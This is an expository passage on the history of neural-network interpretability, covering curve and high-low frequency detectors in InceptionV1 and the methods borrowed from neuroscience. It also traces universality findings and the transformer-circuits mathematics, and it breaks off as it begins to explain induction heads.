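When the preferred orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often larger at the end of the curve where the two agree better. Olah and colleagues admit that many smaller weights remain unexplained. The grids also involve an approximation. InceptionV1 first combines the early neurons into a small number of intermediate ones, then applies the 5×5 weights to those. The team multiplied the two steps together:

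w(p) = u₁v₁(p) + u₂v₂(p) + …

Here u₁ is the weight from the early neuron to the first intermediate neuron, v₁(p) is the weight from that intermediate neuron to the later neuron at relative position p, and w(p) is the weight shown in the grid. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two steps.

Another argument rests on how the next layer uses the curve detectors, which feed into detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces through weights arranged as one would expect. Naming these later neurons takes some judgment. One seemed to detect upward-facing curves and, for no clear reason, curves in two other orientations. Photographs then showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

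### Writing the weights by hand

The last of the seven arguments is that a person who understands the circuit can write a new one. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a reimplementation. Olah made the first version by setting all of a network's weights to zero and writing a short Python program to fill them in, without copying the trained values. The program built hundreds of neurons over five layers. Edge detectors feed rudimentary line detectors, these feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and those combine into the final curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

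The team compared the handwritten neurons with the trained ones on synthetic curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations. The handwritten neurons were less robust to changes in color and texture, which suggests what the team's explanation left out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a later review, describes the handwritten circuit as reproducing the main findings from the trained model.

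Olah told 80,000 Hours that one can also splice a rewritten part into the original network in place of the part it imitates. This is a harder test than matching responses one neuron at a time, because the later layers then receive input from the handwritten neurons. The comparison on synthetic curves doesn't measure how much accuracy InceptionV1 would keep on photographs after such a replacement, and close agreement on clean drawings could hide a larger loss on cluttered scenes. The rewrite shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but the evidence on whether the trained neurons do anything else comes from the photographs and the unexplained small weights.

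### Equivariance

It would be hard to understand 50,000 parameters one at a time. The curve circuit is manageable because most of it consists of rotated copies, a pattern called equivariance. If the input rotates, the activity moves to another neuron in the family and otherwise stays the same:

a(θ + φ, rotated x) = a(θ, x)

Here a(θ, x) is the activation, on image x, of the neuron that prefers orientation θ, and "rotated x" is x turned by the angle φ. The relation holds only approximately in a trained network.

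The weights have the same symmetry. The connections from ten early curve detectors to ten later ones form 100 grids of 25 weights, or 2,500 weights in total. But each grid depends mainly on the angle between the two neurons' preferred orientations, and rotating both orientations by the same amount rotates the grid. Someone who understands the ten grids leading into one later neuron therefore roughly understands all 100. Across the whole curve circuit, the symmetry reduces the amount there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

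Convolution builds in copies of each feature detector at different positions, but InceptionV1 learned the rotated copies in training. Equivariance was one of several recurring patterns that the team called motifs, a term from systems biology.

The thread also described regularities on a larger scale. InceptionV1 divides some layers into parallel branches that temporarily exchange no information, and neurons with related functions tend to end up in the same branch. All 30 curve-related features in the layer mixed3b are in one of its four branches, according to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's summary of work by Voss and colleagues (2021). Voss and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop in training causes this grouping. In the final layer of common vision models, the weights form horizontal bands when displayed as images, a pattern known as weight banding.

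### Dog heads and blurred backgrounds

Curves are simple shapes that researchers expected to find. Two other case studies tested whether the approach also worked for complex objects and for features that nobody had thought of.

InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and the network has many neurons for dog heads. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers in which one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end both excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Because of the inhibition, the circuit works a little like an "exclusive or", responding more to evidence for one direction than for both at once.

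The weights also depend on position. A head excites a neuron that detects a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. Where the pathways meet, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the center in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place in both cases. The network could have used a cruder method and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some connections reach dog-head neurons more directly, bypassing the two pathways.

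The team tested this account by editing the network. Olah reported in the 2020 talk that when they removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is stronger evidence than a tidy pattern of weights, which could exist without affecting the network's classifications.

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smoothness on the other. Like curve detectors, they come in families covering different orientations. They help the network find the edges of objects, especially in photographs with a sharp subject against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which neuroscientists had already found in animals. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors. This matters because researchers who search a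 network for features they guessed in advance will mostly confirm their guesses. The detectors confused the team at first, but the methods used to study curve detectors also worked on them with some adjustments.

### Texture and scale

Many researchers at the time thought that vision networks relied mostly on texture. Geirhos and others reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet favor texture over shape. Brendel and Bethge found in 2019 that a model that tallies small patches of an image, regardless of their arrangement, classifies ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. If InceptionV1 works this way, its "dog head detector" might instead detect a kind of fur found only on heads, or just a snout.

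Olah addressed this doubt for one neuron. Its feature visualization shows eyes, snout and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, and a pure fur detector would not need that arrangement. The dog-head circuit is better evidence, because its weights depend on where the parts are and which way the animal faces. This evidence shows that some neurons respond to arrangement, but not how much the final classification depends on those neurons, so the texture results could still accurately describe the network's behavior as a whole. Olah and colleagues remarked that researchers often lacked the language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is merely correlated with the object.

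The objection about scale is harder to answer. *Curve Detectors* reports that understanding its ten neurons took months, not the week originally expected. By the 2020 talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers, but InceptionV1 was already an old and small model. In the 2021 interview, Olah called scale the main downside of circuits and put the largest carefully understood circuit at 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many.

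Olah gave several reasons for optimism. Large models might be easier to understand in some respects, and motifs such as equivariance can reduce the work by a factor of ten or more. Society might pay for a great deal of human labor if the stakes were high enough. Researchers might also find larger units, comparable to tissues in a body, and study those instead of single neurons. *Curve Detectors* adds that most of the months of work went into details, and that a feature visualization and some photographs had been enough to understand the basics at first glance.

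That last point is persuasive for a catalogue of neurons but less so for a complete account of a network, which also needs the weights. The argument from motifs also had a gap, because its best example depends on rotation, which has no obvious equivalent in text. In 2021 these problems were mostly reasons to keep trying. The talk acknowledged that no one yet completely understood any non-trivial network, and proposed fully understanding InceptionV1 as a challenge.

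### Universality since 2020

The anecdotal evidence in *Zoom In* was that two low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1. The team also found them in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

Olah and colleagues called for stronger evidence that different networks learn the same features. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be correlated, even though they are different features. A convincing study would first establish what the features are in each model, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them over several layers.

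By 2021 Olah was more confident. He told 80,000 Hours that different networks learn "literally" the same weights between the same neurons, which he found more remarkable than the same features recurring. He limited the claim mainly to early layers. Later layers differ with the training data, so models trained on scenes have neurons for the viewing angle of a building, while ImageNet models have neurons for dogs. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, had familiar early features but much more abstract late ones, including a neuron that responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to his written name.

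Work since 2024 has extended the evidence for shared features more than the evidence for shared circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the old test for curve detectors to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them by attention. The researchers made images with a curve in every patch, varied the angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation at each angle. They found curve detectors, so these features do not depend on convolution. They also found features that respond to a patch's position in the image. Convolutional networks are less able to learn these because they apply the same weights everywhere.

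Taking the highest activation makes the test easier to pass, because it shows that a feature prefers certain angles but doesn't rule out that it responds to other things. The new curve detectors found in InceptionV1 in 2024 also complicate comparisons, because if some features exist only as combinations of neurons, a neuron-by-neuron comparison of two networks will miss matches. The results for transformers leave open whether the same circuits form, since a transformer has no 5×5 grids between its layers to compare with those in InceptionV1. The claim that networks learn the same circuits still rests mainly on the convolutional networks that Olah's team examined.

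## What was taken from neuroscience and biology, and what was not

Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in animals before anyone found them in InceptionV1, and Olah's team used neuroscientists' methods to test the InceptionV1 neurons. Three of its seven arguments that these neurons detect curves rely on photographs, synthetic images and tuning curves, which the team calls "classic methods from visual neuroscience". The team cites a 1962 paper by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose experiments on cats showed how much one could learn by studying neurons one at a time.

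### Methods from experiments on animals

Hubel and Wiesel placed a fine electrode beside a neuron in the visual cortex of an anesthetized cat, projected shapes onto a screen, and recorded the cell's electrical pulses, or spikes. Spots of light usually had little effect. A bar or an edge could set off a burst of spikes if it had the right orientation and fell on the right small part of the screen, the cell's receptive field. Finding a cell's preferred stimulus, the one that makes it respond most, could take hours of trial and error. Olah's team did the same search by computer when it picked out the photographs that most activate an artificial neuron.

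Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell responds to stripes of one orientation, but only when the light and dark stripes fall in particular places. A complex cell also prefers one orientation but keeps responding when the stripes shift sideways. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at different positions. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses because they could not see the connections.

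A tuning curve quantifies a cell's preference. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, keeps the rest fixed and plots the response. Suppose a bar at 0° produces 2 spikes per second, a bar at 45° produces 40, and a bar at 90° produces 2 again. The curve peaks at 45°, and its width shows how selective the cell is. A cell that produced 40 spikes per second at every angle would also respond strongly to bars, but its response would not indicate their orientation.

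In an artificial network, the activation replaces the spike count. *Curve Detectors* used tuning curves for orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and varied both the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. The researchers varied the ratio to check that the preference for certain orientations did not depend on one choice of pattern. All fifteen high-low frequency detectors they had found in the layer mixed3a preferred a limited range of orientations.

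They could then examine the connections between neurons, which Hubel and Wiesel could not do. The strongest connections to these detectors came from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer. Tuning curves for the groups showed that one responds to fine detail and the other to coarse patterns, mostly regardless of orientation. A detector gets its orientation from the arrangement of the weights, which favor fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other.

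Tools shared by neuroscience and machine learning were not always borrowed. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on the exchange between the two fields, notes that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscientists' tools. Feature visualization, for instance, resembles the search for a preferred stimulus but came from optimization. The evidence of borrowing is stronger for tuning curves, because a neuroscientist had criticized the team for leaving them out.

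### Critics and recruits

In 2019 Brian Wandell, a vision scientist at Stanford, criticized Olah's team for not using tuning curves and stressed the importance of families of neurons. Olah and colleagues write that this made their work much stronger. Their main case study, published in 2020, included tuning curves and treated the curve detectors as a family. Olah had already noticed in 2018 that several neurons detected the same curve in different orientations, so Wandell did not discover the family. But the researchers did change their experiments after his criticism, and few other links between the two fields are so well documented.

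Olah had also presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center, a neuroscience institute in Berkeley, before publishing them. *Zoom In* thanks Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn for their "deep engagement" on possible connections with neuroscience. It thanks ten others for comments and support, including Bruno Olshausen, whose work on sparse coding became more relevant once researchers began studying superposition. It also credits neuroscientists in general with teaching the team about weaknesses in its methods.

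The team also took a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Interpretability researchers disagreed on how to judge each other's work. Some wanted benchmarks, while others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues instead made factual claims about single neurons and argued that their evidence seemed to meet the standards of neuroscience, a field with long experience of judging such claims.

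Olah hoped to bring neuroscientists into the field as well. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger posted in November 2019 (evhub, 2019), describes Olah's ideas for turning machine learning into a field that tries to understand its models. One was to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. They already knew how to judge evidence about circuits and had a feel for recurring patterns, which might be as useful as expertise in machine learning. They would get funding, much easier experiments and plenty of unclaimed results. Olah commented that the post was a "pretty accurate" account of his views.

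Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post a year or so later, noted that people understand their own concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network could therefore use understandable concepts that nobody manages to extract. This difficulty also weakens the case for recruiting neuroscientists, since their field has not solved the problem.

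At least one leading circuits researcher did come from biology, though he trained as a pure mathematician. Josh Batson, who leads the circuits effort at Anthropic, previously worked on genomics and computational microscopy, according to the host who introduced his lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* at Stanford. Nothing suggests that Olah's 2019 proposal influenced his move into circuits research. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Interpretability*, Batson compares untrained networks to physical systems and trained ones to biological systems, full of accidents left over from how they evolved.

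### Motifs, cells and microscopes

The circuits researchers took the idea of a motif from systems biology, the study of how genes, proteins and cells work together as networks. In a transcription network, the protein made from one gene can raise or lower the activity of another. Uri Alon and others found that certain small wiring patterns, which they called motifs, occur in these networks far more often than in comparable random ones. Once someone has worked out how a motif behaves, they can use that knowledge wherever the motif appears.

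According to the acknowledgments and credits in *Zoom In*, Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced Nick Cammarata to circuit motifs, and Cammarata brought the idea to the rest of the team. Gabriel Goh had already found the team's first recurring pattern in the weights, but systems biology gave the team a name for such patterns and a reason to collect them. The most useful motif, equivariance, comes from the mathematics of symmetry.

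Alon's methods were harder to borrow. Olah explains in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note from October 2021, that many classic methods for studying motifs assume a sparse graph, in which most possible connections are missing. Neural networks are not sparse by default. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, every possible wiring pattern between them is present, so counting them is uninformative. Researchers first have to decide which weights are large enough to matter. *Zoom In* uses "motif" to mean an abstract pattern that recurs, without a comparison to random networks.

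Olah did find one close match. In the genetic motif called a toggle switch, two genes suppress each other and each sustains its own activity, so one ends up on and the other off. InceptionV1 has no loops, but its successive layers can stand in for successive moments. The two pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other at each step in a similar way. Suppose each pathway passes on twice its own activation minus the other's, with negative results set to zero:

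L′ = max(0, 2L − R),  R′ = max(0, 2R − L)

If the left pathway starts at 6 and the right at 4, the next layer has 8 and 2, and the layer after that has 14 and 0, so a slight lead ends with only one pathway active. When Olah's team published their description of the dog-head circuit in 2020, they didn't mention toggle switches, which suggests that the similarity was noticed later.

*Zoom In* also compares the circuits work to the discovery of cells. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a seventeenth-century book of drawings made with a microscope, included the first picture of a cell. According to Olah and colleagues, microscopes had been around for about fifty years before Hooke's book made people take them seriously. They used the story to reassure interpretability researchers who worried that their work was too qualitative to count as science.

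The essay's three claims also follow a precedent from biology. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues took this as a reason to state their own claims strongly, even if one of them might be wrong.

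Neither comparison probably changed the team's experiments. Olah was already making pictures of neurons in 2015 and trying to read weights in 2018, well before the essay appeared. The comparison with cells may have influenced how the team thought about universality. The essay argues that biologists might study only a few important species if every species had cells with different organelles, and that circuits researchers would similarly have to study only a few important networks if every network were different. But the team could have reached this conclusion without thinking about cells.

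### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

Neuroscientists have long joked about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary biological neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported something similar in people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to various photographs of Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, even in costume, and to her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

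In 2021 Gabriel Goh and others reported that CLIP has multimodal neurons, which respond to the same subject in pictures and in writing. One of them responds to Spider-Man. Nobody designed CLIP to have such neurons, and finding them did not depend on the 2005 study of similar neurons in the human brain, so the resemblance was only noticed afterwards.

CLIP probably learned to treat a photograph of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "Spider-Man" alike because it was trained to match images with captions, and both tend to have captions that mention him. People also learn faces and names together, so the brain and CLIP may have reached similar solutions because they faced similar problems. How far the similarity extends is less clear, because Quiroga's team could show each patient only a limited set of pictures, while researchers can run CLIP on millions.

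### High-low frequency detectors in mice

If networks and brains develop the same features, researchers might find a feature in a network first and later in an animal. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that such a discovery would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They looked for invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a biological neuron's response strong. Simple and complex cells differ in their invariances. Researchers had mostly tested for invariances they already suspected, but Ding and colleagues used a procedure called an inception loop to search without a specific guess.

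1. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of biological neurons in the primary visual cortex.
2. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict each cell's response to any image. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correction for noise in the recordings.
3. They used the trained networks to make the image that should most excite each cell, and then 20 more that should excite it at least 85% as much while differing from each other as far as possible.
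4. The next day they showed these images to the same cells.

The last two steps amount to feature visualization with a diversity term, so here neuroscientists borrowed a method from artificial networks.

In 500 cells from eight living mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the intended 85%. As a control, the researchers changed the best image in random directions. Although these control images were closer to the best image pixel by pixel, they produced only 55% as much response as the varied images did.

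For many cells, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in all the varied images, while the other contained a texture whose position could shift freely from image to image. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. These produced 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images in which a shifting texture filled the whole field. In about three quarters of the cells, the shifting part had finer detail than the fixed part.

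They also investigated what such cells might be for. They took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different striped patterns. The predictive networks predicted that 99.1% of the cells would prefer an image containing a boundary, and that differences in frequency would matter more than differences in orientation. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, who worked on the study, said that the classic cells respond to edges defined by brightness, while these two-part cells respond to differences in texture or frequency, which help to separate an object from its background.

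In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah had raised the concern that when researchers optimize an image on a network that imitates a biological neuron, some of the image's content may excite only the network. Ding and colleagues partly addressed this by masking parts of the best image and measuring the living cells again. Masking the fixed part lowered the response to 74%, and masking the shifting part lowered it to 33%. Both parts therefore mattered to the animal's own cells, although this does not show that every detail in them did.

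The cells Ding and colleagues studied resemble high-low frequency detectors, but less closely than the name suggests. Ding and colleagues define them mainly by which part of the image can shift and which must stay fixed, and report the difference in frequency as a further finding. The tests in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* varied orientation and frequency, so they don't show whether the artificial neurons tolerate shifts on one side only. The mouse study also has no counterpart to the two groups of neurons that feed the detectors in InceptionV1, so it supports the claim that features recur but not that circuits do.

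The study was also not designed to test a prediction. Ding and colleagues draw the comparison in their discussion, and they toned it down before publication. In the 2025 version of their preprint, they wrote of a "striking resemblance" and suggested that universal representations govern biological and artificial vision. In the published article, they wrote that the two "closely" parallel each other and may share a common feature. Sophia Sanborn, whom *Zoom In* thanks, is a coauthor of the later versions, so the two groups were linked by the time the article came out. She was not a coauthor of the first version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, which Ding, Tran and colleagues posted in 2023.

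Researchers found these cells without looking for high-low frequency detectors, so the match is more convincing than one from a targeted search. It also suggests that InceptionV1's detectors are not just a product of photographers blurring the background. Laboratory mice do not grow up looking at photographs, so a difference in fine detail is probably a useful sign of an object's edge more generally.

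### Two notes by Olah

Olah wrote in March 2021 that he did not know "anything much about actual neuroscience". The note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, lists what makes his job easier than a neuroscientist's and argues that interpretability researchers should exploit these advantages ruthlessly. They can record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise, and the neurons are unchanged when they return later. They can delete a neuron or edit a single weight. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network, so everyone who works on InceptionV1 can look up the same car detector. They also have fewer neurons to study, because convolution reuses the same weights at every position. Olah estimated that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000.

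The greatest advantage over neuroscience is probably access to the weights. In InceptionV1, a researcher can look up the exact strength of any connection. Ding and colleagues used one of the best maps of connections in any brain, covering a piece of mouse visual cortex where researchers had recorded more than 75,000 neurons. After selecting cells with reliable recordings and checking the wiring, they had 706 connected pairs, all starting from 19 cells. The receiving cell was on average more tolerant of changes than the sending cell, as Hubel and Wiesel's proposal suggests, but the difference was only slightly larger than in nearby unconnected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on the study's scale).

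In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, seven months later, Olah was more interested in the similarities. He had once doubted that the connection with neuroscience was more than superficial, but now thought it "very deep", because his team kept finding things that neuroscientists had already discovered, most recently multimodal neurons, which it found in CLIP.

The two notes are compatible, since a network can resemble a brain and still be far easier to study. But Olah's reason for changing his mind counts against the idea that his team borrowed its findings. If it had taken its features from neuroscience, finding the same features in a network would have been much less surprising.

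The repeated matches are better evidence that networks and brains have something in common, although part of the similarity may come from how the networks were designed. Ding and colleagues note that the idea of building tolerance to change in stages, which goes back to Hubel and Wiesel, inspired the design of convolutional networks. Neuroscience had therefore influenced InceptionV1's architecture before training began. That might help explain why its early layers resemble the visual cortex, but it hardly explains why CLIP has a neuron that responds to Spider-Man.

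Olah's October note contains many looser analogies. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is like a gene with several unrelated effects. Features that recur across networks are like the echolocation that bats and dolphins evolved separately. The distinctive patterns of weights in later layers are like tissues. Olah called these analogies speculative, but said they had been closely tied to his thinking for several years. Some may have guided research before he wrote them down, though he doesn't identify an experiment in the note that came from one.

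### Whether the borrowed methods work

Neuroscientists' methods may not be good enough to explain a complicated system. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried several of them on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games and that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip playing three games and treated its transistors as if they were neurons.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running video games. It removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Some removals stopped only one game, but each of those transistors does a small general job that happens to matter for that game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The paper also plotted tuning curves, and some transistors seemed to be tuned to the brightness of points on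 the screen, although this revealed little about what they did. The methods found patterns in the data but did not recover how the chip processes information.

The study challenges Olah's list of advantages, because Jonas and Kording had most of them. They had the complete wiring, could record every transistor without noise and could intervene as they liked, but this access alone did not make the methods work.

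The Transmitter's article adds results from machine learning. One problem is the number of experiments needed. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behavior, silencing one at a time has no effect, so the researcher has to silence both together to learn that they matter. In the worst case, a full account of a circuit requires testing a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, and 300 neurons have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Accepting an approximate account does not remove the problem.

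Interventions can also misidentify which part of a network is responsible for a behavior. Strong artificial stimulation of a group of neurons may change a behavior through a path that the network does not normally use, yet researchers usually conclude from such a change that the group is responsible for the behavior. Researchers have also changed specific behaviors by editing weights outside the part that such experiments had identified. Simplified summaries of a network's activity can mislead too, because they can match its behavior on familiar data but fail on new data. The article concludes that these findings should make neuroscientists worry about their own field as well.

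Circuits researchers can reply that a worst-case result applies to the hardest possible network, and that trained networks may be easier to understand, as the curve circuit was because of its symmetry. Besides using tuning curves and deletions, the team read the weights, checked how later neurons used the circuit's output, and built a working copy by hand. Jonas and Kording's methods did not reveal enough to rebuild the chip.

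Goh proposed an even stricter test in a comment on evhub's post. An interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original without changing its final accuracy. Passing this test would largely answer the worry about misleading interventions, at least for the kinds of images used to measure accuracy. In 2019 Goh wrote that the team was making progress toward it on a vision model. The handwritten curve circuit was a partial step, but it covered a small part of InceptionV1 and matched the original only approximately. The borrowed methods helped show what individual neurons respond to, but the strongest evidence about how the network computes came from reading and rewriting weights, which neuroscientists cannot do.

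### The 2026 keynote to neuroscientists

In March 2026 Olah again asked neuroscientists for help, in a keynote to Cosyne, the conference on computational and systems neuroscience. It had 1,366 attendees that year in Lisbon, and Olah spoke to them by video. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, so the main public account is by one attendee, in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

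Olah began with his fears about AI, including weapons, authoritarian governments and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience that they had "two to three years" to influence how AI affects the world. He then described research on language models, including work on internal patterns that correspond to emotions and can be turned up or down by engineers. Throughout the talk he appealed to the neuroscientists to join in. Language models have neurons, as brains do, and they are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them, they probably can't understand the brain either.

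The attendee thought the talk was poorly received. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted memes about the talk in the conference chat. At least one person at a dinner afterwards thought the memes were in poor taste. This is one person's impression of a large room, written about a month later by someone who found discussion of a short deadline exasperating.

The attendee accepted both of Olah's technical arguments, and guessed that a neuroscientist who had failed to understand a microprocessor might "maybe" understand a chatbot. The two disagreed about what neuroscientists want. Ten years earlier, someone curious about intelligence in general could reasonably have chosen neuroscience. The attendee suggested that many of those people have since moved to AI research, which has far more money, and that the ones who stayed mostly want to understand animals and brains.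 Olah had offered them a system that was easier to study, but many of them wanted to understand a different one, and the attendee was still more interested in the intelligence of worms.

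## 2021 and 2022: transformer circuits and induction heads

By 2021 language models such as GPT-3 were coming into wide use, and Olah was leading a project at Anthropic to reverse engineer them. Language models are transformers, a type of network that differs from InceptionV1 in ways that kept several of the methods used to study curve detectors from working. The team made progress by training transformers so small that it could write out the whole calculation as a sum of matrix products. It found an algorithm in one of them, then looked for the same algorithm in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

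### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and predicts the next token. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through the whole model separately at each token's position. Each layer calculates something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream is always the sum of the original vector and the outputs of the layers so far.

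Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions into the current one. Nothing else in the model moves information between positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It contains ordinary neurons, which take their inputs from the stream and apply a function much like the ReLU.

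After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become about 79%, 11% and 11%.

### What did not carry over from vision

Feature visualization was hard to apply, because text can't be changed in small steps as pixels can.

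The connections were also harder to read, because the strength of the connection between two positions in an attention head depends on the text. In InceptionV1, the weight between two curve detectors at a given offset is the same for every image, so a researcher can simply look it up.

The residual stream raises a further difficulty because it has no neurons. A ReLU acts on each number separately, which encourages a network to align its features with individual numbers, but nothing acts on the stream this way. Someone could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and the model would make the same predictions from different numbers. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the 300th number in the stream detects. Researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis.

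MLP layers have neurons, but the team had much less success interpreting them than it had with InceptionV1's. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues dealt with this by studying toy transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. They called the omission "a major weakness", since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

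### The two halves of an attention head

Engineers usually describe an attention head with four matrices. W_Q turns the stream at the current position into a short vector called a query, and W_K turns the stream at each position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. W_V reads a value from each position, and W_O writes the result into the stream. In a typical toy model, the stream has 768 numbers at each position, and each query, key or value has 64.

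Elhage and colleagues multiplied these matrices together in pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K  and  W_OV = W_O W_V

If xᵢ is the stream at position i, the head does the following.

1. It scores each position j up to and including i: score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ.
2. It applies the softmax to the scores, which gives attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
3. It adds to the stream at position i the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ.

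W_QK alone determines where the head reads from, and W_OV alone determines what it copies from there. The team called the corresponding calculations the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Running a model with these products would be very inefficient, because each is a 768×768 matrix that contains no more information than its two thin factors. But the individual numbers in a query or key have no meaning on their own, and only the product affects the model's behavior.

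The split also makes the mathematics much simpler. The only nonlinear part of the head is the calculation of the attention weights. If a researcher records these weights on a text and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the text's tokens (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization). Analyzing the curve circuit had also required multiplying weights, but the team had to ignore a ReLU between the two steps. In an attention-only model, the result is almost exact, and the method works even between distant layers because all layers read from and write to the same stream.

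### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list with a 1 for the current token and zeros for all others, W_E is the matrix that produces the starting vector, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. Such a model cannot use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers contain the same term, because the stream carries the original vector through to the end.

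A layer of attention adds one term for each head:

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + sum over heads and positions j of Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A similar table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues use the two tables to find what they call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind".

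This way of reading the weights also explained some of the models' mistakes. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its OV circuit has access only to "keep", so it must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The team found many such errors.

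Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied. If a token had already appeared, they made it more likely to appear again wherever it would plausibly fit. To detect copying automatically, the team calculated the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. The measure is imperfect, since the 2×2 table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, even though its first token lowers its own logit.

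Whether anyone fully understands a one-layer model depends partly on what counts as full understanding. Each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where no algorithm remains mysterious but there is far too much to hold in one's head. Skip-trigrams are also a slightly loose description, because the softmax normalizes attention across positions, so the attention that "keep" gets depends on the rest of the text.

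### An induction head worked by hand

In a two-layer transformer, heads in the second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already changed, so first-layer heads can influence their queries, keys or values. In the model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the important influence was on the keys, and it produced what they named induction heads.

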